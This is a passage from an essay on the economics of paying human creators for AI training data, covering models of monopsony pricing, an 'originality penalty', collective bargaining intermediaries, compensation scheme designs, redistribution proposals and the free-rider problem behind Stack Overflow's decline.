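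Dai and colleagues found a problem that arises even when creators have firm rights over their work. In their model, a single AI company offers a price $p$ per unit of effort, and effort $h$ costs the creator $\tfrac{c}{2}h^2$. The creator chooses $h = p/c$, so the company pays $ph = ch^2$ in total. If the work is completely original, each unit of effort adds 1 to the value of the AI. Society gains most when the last unit costs as much as it adds, at $h = 1/c$. The company maximises $h - ch^2$ instead, which gives

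$$h = \frac{1}{2c},$$

or half the ideal effort. It buys less in order to keep the price low.

Creators who follow common trends lose less than original ones. When there are very many of them, their effort falls only to about 79% of the ideal. Much of their writing repeats other people's, so the ideal is already low and the company gains little by going further below it. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". It means that the market falls further short of what original work deserves, not that such work gets a lower price per unit.

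Dai and colleagues argue that the price may not rise when original work becomes scarce, because original and AI-assisted creators respond differently to prices. Original work depends on expertise that takes years to acquire, while AI tools let other people produce more almost immediately. For example, if there are 100 creators of each kind, and doubling the price increases the number of original creators to 141 and the number of AI-assisted creators to 400, the share of creators who are original falls from 50% to 26%.

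If the company can't tell them apart, it has to pay everyone the same price. In the extreme case where AI-assisted work adds nothing new, the price cannot exceed

$$p^* = \frac{N_O}{N_O + N_C},$$

where $N_O$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of original and AI-assisted creators at that price, and original work is worth 1. For example, if there are $6p$ AI-assisted creators for every original one, the ceiling is 1/3. If better AI tools raise this to $20p$, the ceiling falls to 1/5, and some experts may find better-paid work elsewhere.

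Dai and colleagues assumed the difference in how the two groups respond and did not measure it. The trap also disappears if the buyer can recognise original work and pay more for it. Attestation might help with this, though proving that a person wrote something doesn't prove that it is original.

One proposed remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators together, somewhat like the organisations that collect royalties for songwriters. It uses a price per unit and a fixed payment. With $c = 1$, an original creator working alone with the company puts in an effort of 0.5, so the company makes a profit of 0.25 and the creator gains 0.125. The intermediary raises the price to 1, which doubles effort, and then returns a fixed 0.25 to the company, so each side gains 0.25. This assumes that the intermediary costs nothing to run, that both sides bargain equally well, and that the intermediary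 knows how original each creator is. In the United States it would probably also need an exemption from competition law.

Paying creators for training data can reduce sales of their work. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) modelled a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated alternatives, as some stock-photo sites do. Without payment for training data, the platform has to keep creators' sales high enough that they stay, because creators who leave take their data with them. Once it pays for data, it can keep them without protecting their sales. It raises the price of their work, and the weaker of the model's two creators ends up selling nothing and earning only data payments. Both creators are better off, but consumers are worse off. The weaker creator still supplies data but no longer has an audience, which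 might suit a photographer but not someone who answers questions on a forum because other people read them.

A scheme's design therefore matters as much as its budget. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) proposes paying extra only for work whose revenue passes a threshold. In its model, this encourages valuable human work and reduces data pollution without an AI detector. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies creators who benefit from one another's work through shared AI models and are tempted to leave the effort to others. Contests that divide a fixed reward by relative quality can then fail to reach a stable pattern. Paying each creator a set rate for the quality of their own work avoids this. There is no evidence from a real platform for either scheme.

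### Redistribution and paid knowledge work

Vincent and colleagues suggest supporting contributors more broadly by sharing AI profits with the public, so that more people have time to map their neighbourhood, review products or answer questions. They admit that few people would become devoted Wikipedia editors because of the payments, and that AI profits in early 2025 could not have funded such a programme. The proposal also depends on their untested idea that financial pressure keeps people from contributing.

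Their other, more direct proposal is to pay people well to write, check claims, organise references and answer questions, with some freedom to choose what they work on. Suppose 1,000 people earn $100,000 a year and each answer ten questions a day for 220 working days. They would write 2.2 million answers a year, about one for every question Stack Overflow received in its best year. This would cost $100 million a year, less than 2% of the $7 billion that willdepue thinks AI companies spend annually on outside data.

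Paying staff would not bring in questions, however, because most people with a real problem now ask a chatbot. The staff could work from donated chat logs, or from questions that AI systems fail to answer, if AI companies agreed to share them.

### Why companies may not pay in time

Each AI company benefits from public knowledge but bears only a small part of the loss when that knowledge shrinks. Suppose ten companies of equal size train on the same forum. If one redesigned its chatbot to send people back to the forum, it would lose 3 in business and produce new data worth 10 in total. All ten companies could use the data, so the one that paid would get back only 1. If all ten did the same, each would spend 3 and gain 10, but none has a reason to go first.

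A company that pays experts under a private contract for data nobody else can use keeps the full benefit. Competition therefore pushes companies towards closed data even when open data would be worth more to all of them together. A law or a joint fund could make every company contribute to open data, and a collective of creators could insist on open publication as part of a deal.

The main objection to such measures is that the market will solve the problem on its own. As useful data becomes scarce, its price should rise and people should produce more of it. Companies already spend billions on experts and old books, which supports this view. The objection is most convincing for skills that many customers want, and for data that someone can produce at any time.

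A community may not last that long. In the community model with a constant inflow of newcomers, suppose a chatbot raises the yearly loss rate from 0.45 to 0.56, and payments to members could bring it back down to 0.50. The payments rescue the community only if its size is still above 0.5. Below that, it keeps shrinking to 0.14 despite them. Shrinking from the normal size of 1.82 to 0.5 takes about 67 years, so buyers have plenty of time to start paying. If the chatbot raises the loss rate to 0.70 instead, they have about seven and a half years and must pay for a much larger reduction. These numbers are only illustrative, but Stack Overflow's collapse took less than four years.

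OpenAI's 2024 partnership with Stack Overflow did not stop the site's decline. Perhaps the money came too late or went to the wrong people, or perhaps AI companies no longer valued new posts enough to save the site. In that second case, the market worked for the companies, but people who used the forum without training models on it lost out.
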